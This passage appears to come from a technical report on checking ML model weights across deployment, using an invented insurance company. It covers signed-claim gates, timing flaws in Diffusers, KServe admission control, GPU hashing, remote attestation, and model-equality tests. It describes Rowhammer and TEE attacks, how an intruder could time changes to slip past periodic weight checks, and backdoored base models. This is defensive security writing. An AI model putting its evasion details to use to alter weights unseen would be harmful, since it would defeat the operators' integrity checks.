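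A check at load time can compare the files with the ones the reviewers approved, but only if the reviewers left a list of hashes. The comparison may take only seconds, but it can't repeat the review.

### A gate for signed claims

Tan and colleagues propose an "attestation-aware promotion gate" that a model must pass before it enters a training, fine-tuning or production environment. The gate's inputs are the model's files and signed claims about its training and release. The release claims give the model's hash, file format, whether it includes custom code, the results of earlier scans and tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

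The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and runs its own scans. For high-risk models, it can also use results from a sandbox. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and writes a machine-readable record of its reasons.

The gate has a quarantine option because many models arrive without signed claims. In one example, a team downloads a model with no named signer, in a format that can run code during loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would resolve the problem, such as a signature or conversion to a safer format. A person then decides what to do. If a trial load in a sandbox shows the model starting programs or opening network connections, the gate blocks it.

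Tan and colleagues plan to measure the gate's coverage as the share of steps in known attacks that trigger at least one rule. A gate that flagged everything would score 100%, so the coverage figure will mean little without the false-alarm count they also plan to publish.

A server can later use the hash in the signed claims to check that it has the approved files, but the gate doesn't enforce this check. Tan and colleagues also limit the approved model's permissions and network access, which would reduce the damage if the gate approved a harmful model.

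### A check 0.3 seconds too early

The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between verifying something and using it, during which it can change. Days may pass between a gate's approval and a load, but a change can also happen in a gap of less than a second inside one program.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described several such flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound. Diffusers has the same `trust_remote_code` setting as the transformers library, but it enforced the setting while downloading the model and decided which files to run in a later step. If that step found code that the download check had missed, the code ran.

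In one case the library requested the configuration file from the hub, checked it, and then requested the rest of the repository. Each request returned the newest version, so if the repository changed between the two requests, the library loaded files it had never checked. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could hardly time a change to hit one chosen victim, but Zaban and Shani consider it a realistic danger for repositories that many people download. The gap closes once a machine has all the files in its local cache. A server that starts with an empty disk is still exposed at every start, because it has to download the files again.

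Another case did not depend on timing. When a user loaded a model from a local folder, the library skipped both the download and the check. A company that kept a local copy of each model, which is otherwise good practice, got no protection from the setting. According to The Hacker News, the library's maintainers advised anyone who couldn't upgrade immediately to search such folders for unexpected Python files.

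Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code. Because the check now happens just before the code runs, it no longer matters how the files reached the machine or whether they changed on the way. Neither Zaban and Shani nor The Hacker News describes a real attack that used the flaws. However, OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), a database entry for the timing flaw, is dated 15 July, so a company that relied on it to know when to upgrade would have kept the old version for nearly eleven weeks after the fix.

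Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in transformers, the library the insurance company is more likely to use. Once a user has allowed custom code, some loading routes check one commit but fetch the code from a newer one. The library prints a warning that the file has changed but still runs it, and nobody is there to read the warning during an automatic start at night. Requesting a specific commit prevents the substitution.

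### What admission control can check

Many organisations serve models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. It runs them in pods, each of which holds one or more containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. Before creating a pod, the cluster can apply admission control, a set of rules that may accept, change or refuse the request. Every new pod has to pass these rules, so they seem a natural place to require an approved model.

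*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* examines how far this works in KServe, where a model can reach the server by four paths. Its author, Georgii Kliukovkin, wrote the code for two of them, so he is not neutral, but he published his test programs and raw data.

| Path | How the model arrives | What downloads it | Can admission control tie the request to the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
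| Modelcar | In a container image that runs beside the server | The cluster's container software | Yes |
| Image volume | In a container image that the server reads as a folder | The cluster's container software | Yes |
| Initializer image download | In a container image that KServe unpacks | KServe's storage initializer | No |
| Object storage or hub | As separate files | KServe's storage initializer | No |

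On the first two paths, the request for a pod names the container image and can include its digest. Admission control can check that digest against the company's approved list. The cluster's own software then downloads the image and delivers the content that matches the digest.

On the other two, the request contains only the model's address. KServe's documentation describes the storage initializer as a program that runs before the server and downloads the model. Admission control has already accepted the pod by then, so it can't check the files the initializer downloads. It could look up the address and record the current hash, but, as with Diffusers, someone could change the files before the initializer fetched them.

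Packaging a model as a container image therefore does not guarantee that it can be verified. Verification depends on which program downloads the image, so the same image can be verifiable on the first two paths but not on the third.

Even on the first two paths, the request has to identify the image by digest, because someone can move a tag to another image. According to KServe's documentation, the cluster downloads an image tagged "latest" again whenever a pod restarts or the service scales up. Its warning is about the delay, but each download could also bring a different model. Kliukovkin adds that current admission tools need special configuration to read the image reference on the second path.

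An approval that names only the serving program has a similar weakness. Red Hat promotes a feature of OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, that lets data scientists publish new model versions without changing the serving containers. This avoids rebuilding a large container for each update, but the container's approval no longer covers the model.

### The cost of hashing at load time

Kliukovkin tested three of the paths with files of up to 140 GB, the size of a 70-billion-weight model in 16 bits. With an image volume, the first start took 76 minutes. Later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds because the machine had kept the image. Object storage took about 40 minutes every time, since each new pod downloaded the model again. These times don't include loading a real language model into GPU memory, because the files held a tiny model padded with random data.

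The 11.7-second start depends on an earlier check because it is too short to include a fresh hash of the whole model. The test machine's disk could read 125 MiB per second, so reading 140 GB would take almost 18 minutes. The company has to trust that nobody has altered the copy on that machine since the cluster downloaded it.

Kliukovkin proposes that the storage initializer verify the models that pass through it, since it handles every byte. KServe already decrypts confidential models at this point. The company would specify an expected hash, a trusted signer or both, along with the model's name and version to prevent rollback.

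Downloading 140 GB took 2,220 seconds in his test, and hashing each piece as it arrived changed that by less than 0.1%. A processor computes hashes faster than the disk and network deliver data, so it can do the hashing while it would otherwise be waiting. Hashing the files after the download raised the total to 3,407 seconds, or 53.4% more, because the machine had to read everything from the disk again.

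At 14 GB, close to the size of the insurance company's 4-bit model, the separate pass added only 13 seconds, or 7%. The machine had 32 GB of memory, enough to hold the file. Kliukovkin didn't measure the time needed to check a signature, which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

Hashing during the download fingerprints the data before it reaches the disk, so it would miss a write error or a change made on the disk a moment later. Hashing the saved file in a second pass would catch both.

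As of July 2026, KServe's maintainers had merged the image-volume path but were still reviewing the initializer's image download and the verification design. The current status of both is unconfirmed. A company that plans to rely on the feature should check the release notes for its version, then test whether KServe rejects a deliberately altered file.

### The model validation operator

Sigstore has a separate tool, the model validation operator, that works on any pod. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains that it watches for new pods with a particular label and adds an init container to them, a program that must finish before the server can start. The init container verifies the model's signature against an identity the company has specified, and if verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

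Sigstore's statement that this ensures "only verified models are ever executed" is true only for pods that had the label when the cluster created them. If an engineer forgets the label, the pod starts unchecked and without an error message. The company would need another admission rule to refuse unlabeled pods. The operator also verifies only files on a storage volume attached to the pod, so it wouldn't check an adapter that the server downloaded later.

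At the time of Sigstore's post, the operator also allowed only one verification policy in each namespace, a subdivision of a cluster. The policy names one folder and one signing method. This is a problem for the insurance company, whose base model and adapter come from different signers. The company can avoid it by putting the approved files in one folder and signing the whole folder itself after the review, so that its signature covers the combination the reviewers tested.

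The tool is still new. Sigstore called it alpha software, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:4276* (2026) announced a "Tech Preview" of it in March 2026. In June, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:24483* (2026) announced the full release of a command-line program for signing and verifying models. Someone still has to run the program, so the check can be forgotten.

### Failing closed

Sometimes a verifier can't complete its check because the signature file is missing, the network is down or the verifier crashes. A system fails closed if it then blocks the model from loading, and fails open if it loads the model anyway.

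Kliukovkin's design blocks loading on any error, because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete a signature. The drawback is that the same attacker or an ordinary network fault can stop new servers from starting. He considers this the right trade-off. For the insurance company it probably is, since a backlog of letters does less harm than wrong summaries in customers' files. The company can limit the disruption by keeping a verified copy of the release in a second place, with its signature and everything needed to check it. A network fault won't affect servers that are already running.

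The design also has a warning mode, in which the server starts even if the check fails, and KServe reports the failure to its operators. Kliukovkin intends this mode for a limited period while a company finds out which of its models lack signatures, and he stresses that it gives no integrity guarantee. A company that turns it on should set a date for turning it off, or the warnings may continue for years. Only cluster administrators can change a team's mode, so a team can't weaken its own checks.

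### Restarts without a check

Kubernetes runs the storage initializer, or the operator's init container, when it starts a pod. If the server crashes but the pod keeps running, Kubernetes restarts only the server's container. The server then reads the model from the pod's folder, where the initializer may have put it weeks earlier, and nothing verifies it again.

In the meantime, another container in the pod or an administrator with permission to run commands there could have changed the files. Kliukovkin's design gives the server read-only access to the folder, which prevents the server from altering the model but doesn't restrict other containers or administrators.

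The insurance company could make the comparison part of the server's start command, so that it runs every time the process starts. On a disk that reads 2 GB per second, hashing 15 GB takes 7.5 seconds. The same check would be too slow for a 140 GB model on Kliukovkin's test machine. For a model that large, the company could delete the pod after a crash and let Kubernetes create a new one, which triggers the full check. The new pod would then have to download the model from object storage again.

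A system can save time by recording that a model has already passed its checks. Kliukovkin points out that this record must identify the model by the hash of its content, never by its address. The model caches in Spolti's examples identify a model by its source address, such as its name on Hugging Face, so two machines that filled their caches from the same address a month apart could hold different files.

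### Changes to a running server

Some servers can load an adapter while they are running. One base model stays in GPU memory, each request specifies an adapter, and the server reads that adapter from a folder or registry if it isn't already loaded. This lets several departments share one base model. But loading an adapter this way doesn't start a pod, so admission control and init containers don't run, and the server itself has to check the adapter.

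The server needs a list that gives the approved hash and strength for each adapter name, and it should refuse anything else. At 2 GB per second, hashing a 200 MB adapter takes a tenth of a second, so speed is no reason to skip the check. A server with limited memory may drop an adapter and read it again later, and it has to repeat the check because the file may have changed. The company should also separate permission to use an adapter from permission to load one, because anyone who can give the server a new file path can change the model.

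An engineer can also replace the base weights without a restart. This is useful during reinforcement learning, when a training program repeatedly sends new weights to the servers that generate its practice answers. The weights may travel directly from one machine's memory to another's, so there may be no file to hash. The sender can instead hash each block of weights and sign the list of hashes, and the receiver can verify the blocks before using them. If the check fails, the receiver keeps answering requests with the old weights, so failing closed doesn't cause an outage.

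The insurance company can avoid live replacement by starting a new server with the new weights, letting the usual checks run and then redirecting traffic to it. This requires a spare GPU for a few minutes, but it makes the update an ordinary load. It also avoids a period in which one process might answer some requests with old weights and others with new ones.

If the company rented a hosted model instead, it would have no files or load events of its own. Its program would send each letter to a provider and request a model by a fixed name, but the provider could change the weights, quantization or standing instructions without changing that name. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change. The company can use one of those, ask for notice of changes in its contract and store any version label returned with each answer, but none of these steps proves which weights the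 provider ran.

Repeating a fixed test can reveal large changes. Suppose the hosted model usually summarises 190 of 200 test letters correctly. If its answers vary at random, the standard deviation of that count is at most

√(200 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 3.1

A result of 187 could easily be chance, but 170 is more than six standard deviations below normal, so something has almost certainly changed. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that isn't in the test letters would leave the count at the normal 190.

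### From Monday's approval to Friday's scale-up

In this invented week, the insurance company runs its own model on two servers. KServe downloads the files from the company's registry, which holds the adapter under the name "claims-current". On Monday the reviewers approve a combination that includes an adapter with the hash e4a8…. On Wednesday an engineer retrains the adapter on newer letters and saves the new file, with the hash 77b1…, under the same name, not realising that servers load whatever file has that name. On Friday a storm brings a rush of claims, and the autoscaler adds a third server.

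The table shows what four possible checks would do. The last two compare hashes with Monday's approval.

| Event | Deployment gate | Admission control | Check during download | Check at each process start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: approval | Scans the files and tests the combination | No pod yet | No download yet | No process yet |
| Tuesday: two servers start | Already finished | Accepts the pods, with only an address to go on | Hashes match | Hashes match |
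| Wednesday: new adapter saved | Does nothing, because nobody submits the file | No new pod | No download | No new process |
| Thursday: one server crashes and restarts in its pod | Already finished | No new pod | Does not run | Hashes match |
| Friday: third server starts | Already finished | Accepts the pod, with the same address as on Tuesday | Finds 77b1… instead of e4a8… and stops the start | Would find the same mismatch |

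With only the gate and admission control, the third server starts normally on Friday and summarises about a third of the letters with an adapter that nobody has tested. The staff might notice occasional odd summaries, but if they resend a letter to investigate, it will probably go to one of the other two servers.

Comparing an adapter's hash with the approved adapter's hash at each load stops a new, unapproved adapter from loading. Checking for the company's signature might not stop it, because the training system may sign every adapter it produces.

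The company has only two servers for a workload that needs three until someone restores the old adapter. The company could have avoided this by having the registry refuse to overwrite approved files, or by letting servers request files by hash instead of by name. The engineer's upload on Wednesday would then have created a separate entry, and Friday's server would have loaded the approved adapter.

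An approval can also become outdated while the files stay the same. Suppose researchers announce on Thursday that the developer's base model contains a backdoor. The files still match Monday's approval, so every hash check on Friday will pass. The servers have to check a current list of approvals before loading the model, so that reviewers can block it by removing its entry. Removing the entry won't affect the two servers that already have the model in memory, so somebody must also stop those.

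### What to record at each load

To find those two servers, the company needs to know which files each one loaded. A load record stores this information. For Friday's refused start, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | Friday, 09:15:42 UTC |
| Host | Machine gpu-07, pod claims-3 |
| Cause | Scale-up |
| Hashes | Base d318…; adapter 77b1…; configuration 41be…; tokenizer c07a…; chat template 8e12…; serving program 60fa… |
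| Adapter strength | 1.0 |
| Signer | Developer's signature on the source weights; company's signature on the adapter |
| Policy version | 12 |
| Approval reference | A-0412, issued on Monday |
| Result | Refused: adapter hash not in approval |

The program that loads the files should compute these hashes from the bytes it reads. If it copies the expected hashes from a configuration file, the record will look correct even if the server loads different files. The policy version lets an auditor work out why a server earlier accepted a model that would fail the current rules.

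The server should send the record to another machine before accepting any requests, so that an intruder who later takes over the server can't erase the record. If each record includes the hash of the previous one, the company can detect deletions from the middle of the log. It can also compare the log with Kubernetes' list of container starts. If the list shows 140 starts of the serving program in a week and the log has 138 records, two starts bypassed the recording step and the company should find out how.

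Records also help when a check fails to stop the wrong file from loading. Suppose the company had only logged hashes on Friday, without enforcing them, and an engineer noticed the wrong adapter on the third server six hours later. If each server handles 200 letters an hour, the third has produced 1,200 of the day's 3,600 summaries. If each summary is stored with the name of the server that produced it, the staff can recheck only those 1,200.

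By then, though, some of the 1,200 summaries may already have influenced decisions on claims. An alert that reaches an engineer within a minute would limit the number to a few, but a monthly review of the log would not. The log also does not record changes to the weights after they reach memory. Its entries can be false too, since an intruder with full control of a server can load one file and report the hash of another.

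## Weights in memory and proof of what is running

Once the engineers restore the approved adapter, the insurance company's third server starts with files that match every approved hash. The serving program then copies the numbers in those files into GPU memory, placing each layer wherever there is space. It may also join several matrices into one or reorder the numbers to suit the GPU. On a server with two GPUs, each might hold half of every matrix. The developer's signature covers the bytes of the files, so a hash of GPU memory can't be checked against the signed manifest.

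To check the copy in memory, the company needs reference hashes of the loaded weights. It can make these by loading the approved files on a clean machine with the same software and settings, then hashing each block of weights. If an update to the serving software changes how the weights are laid out in memory, the company has to make new hashes.

### Hashing on the GPU

Most verification tools hash a model on the CPU and then send it to the GPU, so the check covers a copy that the GPU doesn't use. Some systems, such as NVIDIA's GPUDirect, can skip the CPU and move weights straight from disk to GPU memory. *Sentry* hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive.

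A GPU is fast only when it does thousands of calculations at once, but in ordinary SHA-256 each step needs the result of the one before. *Sentry* divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at the same time and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The company's 15 GB model would have about 1.8 million blocks, and the tree would need 21 levels to reduce them to one root hash.

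*Sentry* also offers a lattice hash, which adds the block hashes together instead of arranging them in a tree:

H = h(1, M₁) + h(2, M₂) + … + h(n, Mₙ) mod q

Here Mᵢ is the i-th block, h is an ordinary hash function and q is a fixed number that keeps the total from growing. Each block's position goes into its hash, because otherwise someone could swap two blocks without changing the sum. When block i changes, the program can update the total without reading the rest of the model:

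H′ = H − h(i, old block) + h(i, new block)

Either method can produce a separate digest for each layer, which shows where the weights have changed rather than only that something has. If a contractor claims to have fine-tuned only the last four layers, the company can check that the digests of all the other layers are unchanged. Layer digests take longer to compute than a single digest, especially for a model with hundreds of small layers.

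The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights, and hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. With SHA3, *Sentry* on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 was up to 269 times faster than the CPU. With SHA-256, which most model signatures use, it was at most 30 times faster, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version copied all the layers into one continuous block first, so it needed room for a second copy of the model.

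### What each method assumes about the host

*Sentry* is designed to detect changes made before the weights reach GPU memory. It assumes that the user's machine is secure, because an intruder who controls the machine can fake the result, just as they could fake a load record.

Intel's proposal, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, requires trust in much less of the machine. It treats the operating system, the storage and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) as possibly hostile. It relies on Intel TDX, a TEE that isolates a whole virtual machine. The paper says its design eliminates the gap between checking and use, but that depends on the planned extension of TDX to GPUs. On the hardware the paper describes as current, an intruder who controls the host can still interfere.

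One of the paper's code examples reads the model file into ordinary memory and sends that data to the GPU for hashing. This checks only the data just read, which may not be the copy the model runs from.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Data in memory can change without any program writing to it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in closely packed rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. In a Rowhammer attack, an attacker does this deliberately to alter data they have no permission to write. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks on ordinary computer memory for about a decade before anyone showed one on a separate graphics card.

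In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits in an A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They had turned off error correction, an optional feature that repairs small memory errors. They then used single bit flips to damage five image-recognition models. The accuracy of one, ResNet50, fell from 80.26% to 0.02%.

One bit can do this because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit number includes a five-bit exponent that sets its size. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips the researchers tried on the models changed this bit. The other two changed less important bits and had almost no effect. The researchers made 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, and reported the worst result, although eight attempts were usually enough.

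A random bit flip is less likely to ruin the insurance company's 4-bit model than a 16-bit one. In one common 4-bit format, a block of 256 weights takes up 1,152 bits, and only two of those are the top exponent bits of the numbers that scale the block. In a 16-bit model, one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so a random flip is 36 times as likely to hit one. But a flip that hits one in the 4-bit model spoils all 256 weights in the block.

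The company would soon notice a model that got everything wrong, but later attacks were harder to notice and reached beyond the weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips on the same type of card, again without error correction, to let an ordinary program read and change any data in GPU memory. They stole secret encryption keys and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library after the library had been loaded into GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed the same, so a fresh hash of them would still have matched.

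From the GPU, the researchers then took full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is a hardware feature that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. heise online's April 2026 news report *GPUBreach* describes two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. According to the report, GeForge could take over the host only with the IOMMU switched off. Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward, which heise online took as a sign that the company did not consider the danger very high.

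### Error correction helps but does not end the problem

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on error correction, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. On the affected cards, each 16 bytes of data get one extra byte for checking, which lets the card repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a different place, and the card then flips a fourth bit that was correct and continues running.

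The early attacks caused too few flips for this to matter. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused far more. Their paper compares the attacks on the A6000 with error correction off:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

On three related cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, GPUThor caused between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte.

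The team then turned on error correction in the A6000 and tested four memory banks, about 1% of the card's memory. The card repaired all single-bit flips, but it detected 94 errors that it could not repair and got one wrong without reporting it. The attack caused about one detected but unrepairable error an hour, and each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. Programs can keep using the damaged data for about 10 milliseconds before they stop.

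The researchers took control of the host through detected errors, which worked only with the IOMMU off, and through the silent error, which worked even with it on. But they found just one silent error, which is too few to estimate how many the whole card would have.

GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor all succeeded on NVIDIA workstation cards from the Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the A30 (HBM2) or the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), and it also failed on several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10, L4 and L40. GPUHammer caused none on the A100 (HBM2e). A different pattern of reads might still work on these cards. The insurance company would need model numbers to tell its cards apart, since the vulnerable A6000 and the L40 both have 48 GB of memory.

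An attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU. The attacker could be a cloud customer who shares the GPU, or could put malicious code in a model repository that the company's engineers then run. If the company has the GPU to itself and runs no outside code, the risk is much lower. Lin and colleagues add that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode gives each GPU to a single virtual machine, so another customer's program could not use their attack to tamper with that virtual machine's data.

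NVIDIA changed its advice on defending against Rowhammer in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computers for research, NVIDIA now says that error correction alone is not a complete defence and recommends combining it with the IOMMU. It also recommends watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November as the date the GPUThor attack code would become public.

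In the GPUHammer tests, turning on error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10% and used about 6.5% of the card's memory. The insurance company would lose about 3 GB of its 48 GB, leaving plenty of room for its 15 GB model.

### Data that no weight hash covers

A language model also keeps temporary data in GPU memory. When many requests start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server processes that text once and reuses the stored result, called a KV cache. All of the insurance company's letter summaries may depend on the same few blocks of this cache.

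Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, tested the effect of flipped bits in a shared KV cache. They flipped the bits with software, so they did not show that a real Rowhammer attack could hit a chosen cache block. In 2,400 trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions almost always left the text readable, though often altered. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen". The damage affected only requests that began with the cached text, and it did not fade over the next 100 requests.

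The researchers propose storing a checksum, a short value computed from each shared block, and checking the block against it before every batch of requests. A flipped bit can then affect at most one batch. The checksum had a negligible effect on speed.

### Checking again while the model runs

The server can also hash its weights repeatedly. An example in Intel's paper repeats the check every 30 seconds. If the insurance company's server handles 200 letters an hour, a change to the weights could affect about two summaries before the next check, compared with 200 if the checks were hourly.

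Hashing the weights every half-minute would probably take little GPU time. If *Sentry*'s 269-fold speedup was measured against the 26-second CPU time for GPT2-XL, the GPU hashed 8.6 GB in about 0.1 seconds. At that rate, hashing the company's 15 GB would take less than 0.2 seconds, or 0.6% of each half-minute.

An intruder who knows the timetable can change the weights just after one check and restore them just before the next. Random timing makes this riskier. If checks occur at random, on average every T seconds, and the altered weights stay in place for d seconds, the chance that no check catches them is

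e^(−d/T)

With T = 30 and d = 5, the intruder escapes detection 85% of the time. Repeated checks are therefore better at finding lasting damage, such as a flipped bit that nobody restores, than at finding a brief, deliberate change.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation means using one machine to check a signed statement from a TEE on another. Suppose the insurance company rents a server during the storm. It doesn't want the server's owner to read the adapter, which it trained on customers' letters, so it encrypts the file and releases the key only to software it recognises.

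1. The server starts a protected virtual machine. Before each piece of software runs, the TEE or software it has already measured computes a hash of that piece and mixes it into a register: R becomes H(R, hash of the new piece). Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value.
2. The loading program, whose own hash is now part of R, creates a temporary key pair inside the protected machine.
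3. The company sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing R, the random number and the temporary public key.
5. The company checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip with up-to-date firmware, and compares R with the value it calculated from software that its engineers have reviewed.
6. The GPU signs a report of its own, which the company checks in the same way.
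7. If everything matches, the company encrypts the adapter's key with the temporary public key. Only the protected machine can decrypt it.

A successful check tells the company less about the weights than it might expect:

| Part of the system | What covers it |
|---|---|
| Operating system and serving program | The processor's report |
| The GPU's identity, firmware and security settings | The GPU's report |
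| Base weights and adapter | Neither report, unless the loading program hashes them |
| Changes in memory after the report | Nothing |

GPU attestation therefore doesn't show which model is in GPU memory. The company can address this by writing the approved hashes into the loading program and making it reject any weights that don't match. Because R includes that program's hash, a correct R then implies that only approved weights can load. The program should hash the weights on the GPU side if possible, for the same reason that *Sentry* does.

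### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

The attestation report is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) describes how to extract such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same coded form, and these repetitions revealed enough to recover the keys. The attack worked on TEEs from Intel and AMD.

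With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a report that describes approved software while running something else. If the insurance company accepted such a report, it would send the adapter's key to the attacker. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing, making an unprotected workload appear protected. Two other attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, used similar devices on older DDR4 memory.

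Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable when a company rents from a large cloud provider with guards and locked rooms, because an outside hacker can't attach a device to the memory over the internet. It is a serious problem when the company doesn't trust the server's owner, who has all the access the attack requires. Attestation still protects against a dishonest administrator who works remotely, but a company that doesn't know the owner should also ask where the machine is and who can open it.

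### Judging a model by its answers

A customer who can't inspect the server can still check its output. The simplest method is to send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, even identical copies will give different answers, so the customer has to compare many answers statistically.

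Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar answers are within each set and between the two sets:

D = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within each set and 0.34 between them. Then D = 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.12. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero. To judge whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the test pools all the answers, splits them at random into two sets many times, and counts how often D is at least 0.12.

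With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would have flagged only one or two by chance. It did not show why the answers differed, and undisclosed quantization is a more likely explanation than an attack.

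A substituted model is usually much easier to detect than a quantized one. Suppose the trusted copy starts its answer to a certain prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time. A quantized version might do so 55% of the time and a completely different model 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at a 5% false-alarm rate, the customer needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each source. This gives about 1,530 for the quantized version but only 20 for the different model. Real tests need fewer because they use whole answers to many prompts.

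The customer can't tell from a failed test alone which of the two has happened, but can repeat the test with a trusted 4-bit copy as the reference. If the service matches that copy, the provider probably quantized the model. If it matches neither reference, the provider may have used another model, another quantization method or a different chat template.

### Evidence from a cooperative provider

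The customer needs far fewer answers if the provider supplies some evidence with each one. In *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal signals. A verifier with the same weights recomputes the signals from the finished answer and checks that they are close enough to the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 2.6 KB for a 300-token summary. In the researchers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

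*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the answer and the random seed that the provider used to choose its words. The verifier uses the same seed to predict each token. An honest provider's tokens should nearly always match, except for occasional rounding differences. The method could distinguish a 4-bit model from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that an answer from the 4-bit model looked more suspicious than one from the original more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, which also uses internal signals, needed only two tokens.

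The false-alarm rate depends on where the verifier sets the threshold, so the AUC alone doesn't give it. Like the statistical test, both methods compare the service with one particular set of weights. If the insurance company has approved its own 4-bit model, it has to use that model as the reference, or every answer from the approved model will look suspicious. None of these methods detects a backdoor in the reference weights, because the service and the verifier would both have it. They might also miss a very small change to the weights that stays within the tolerance for rounding.

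The verifier doesn't have to check every answer, as long as the provider can't tell in advance which ones it will check. If it checks 1% at random and the provider uses the wrong model for 300 letters, the chance that it checks at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The insurance company can use the same approach on its own servers. A separate machine with the approved base model and adapter could regenerate 1% of the day's summaries, using the recorded seeds. Within a day or two, this would probably reveal a wrong adapter or a lasting memory fault, including damage to the shared cache, which a hash of the weights would miss. It would probably miss a change that affected only one customer's letter, because that letter's summary would have a 1% chance of being checked.
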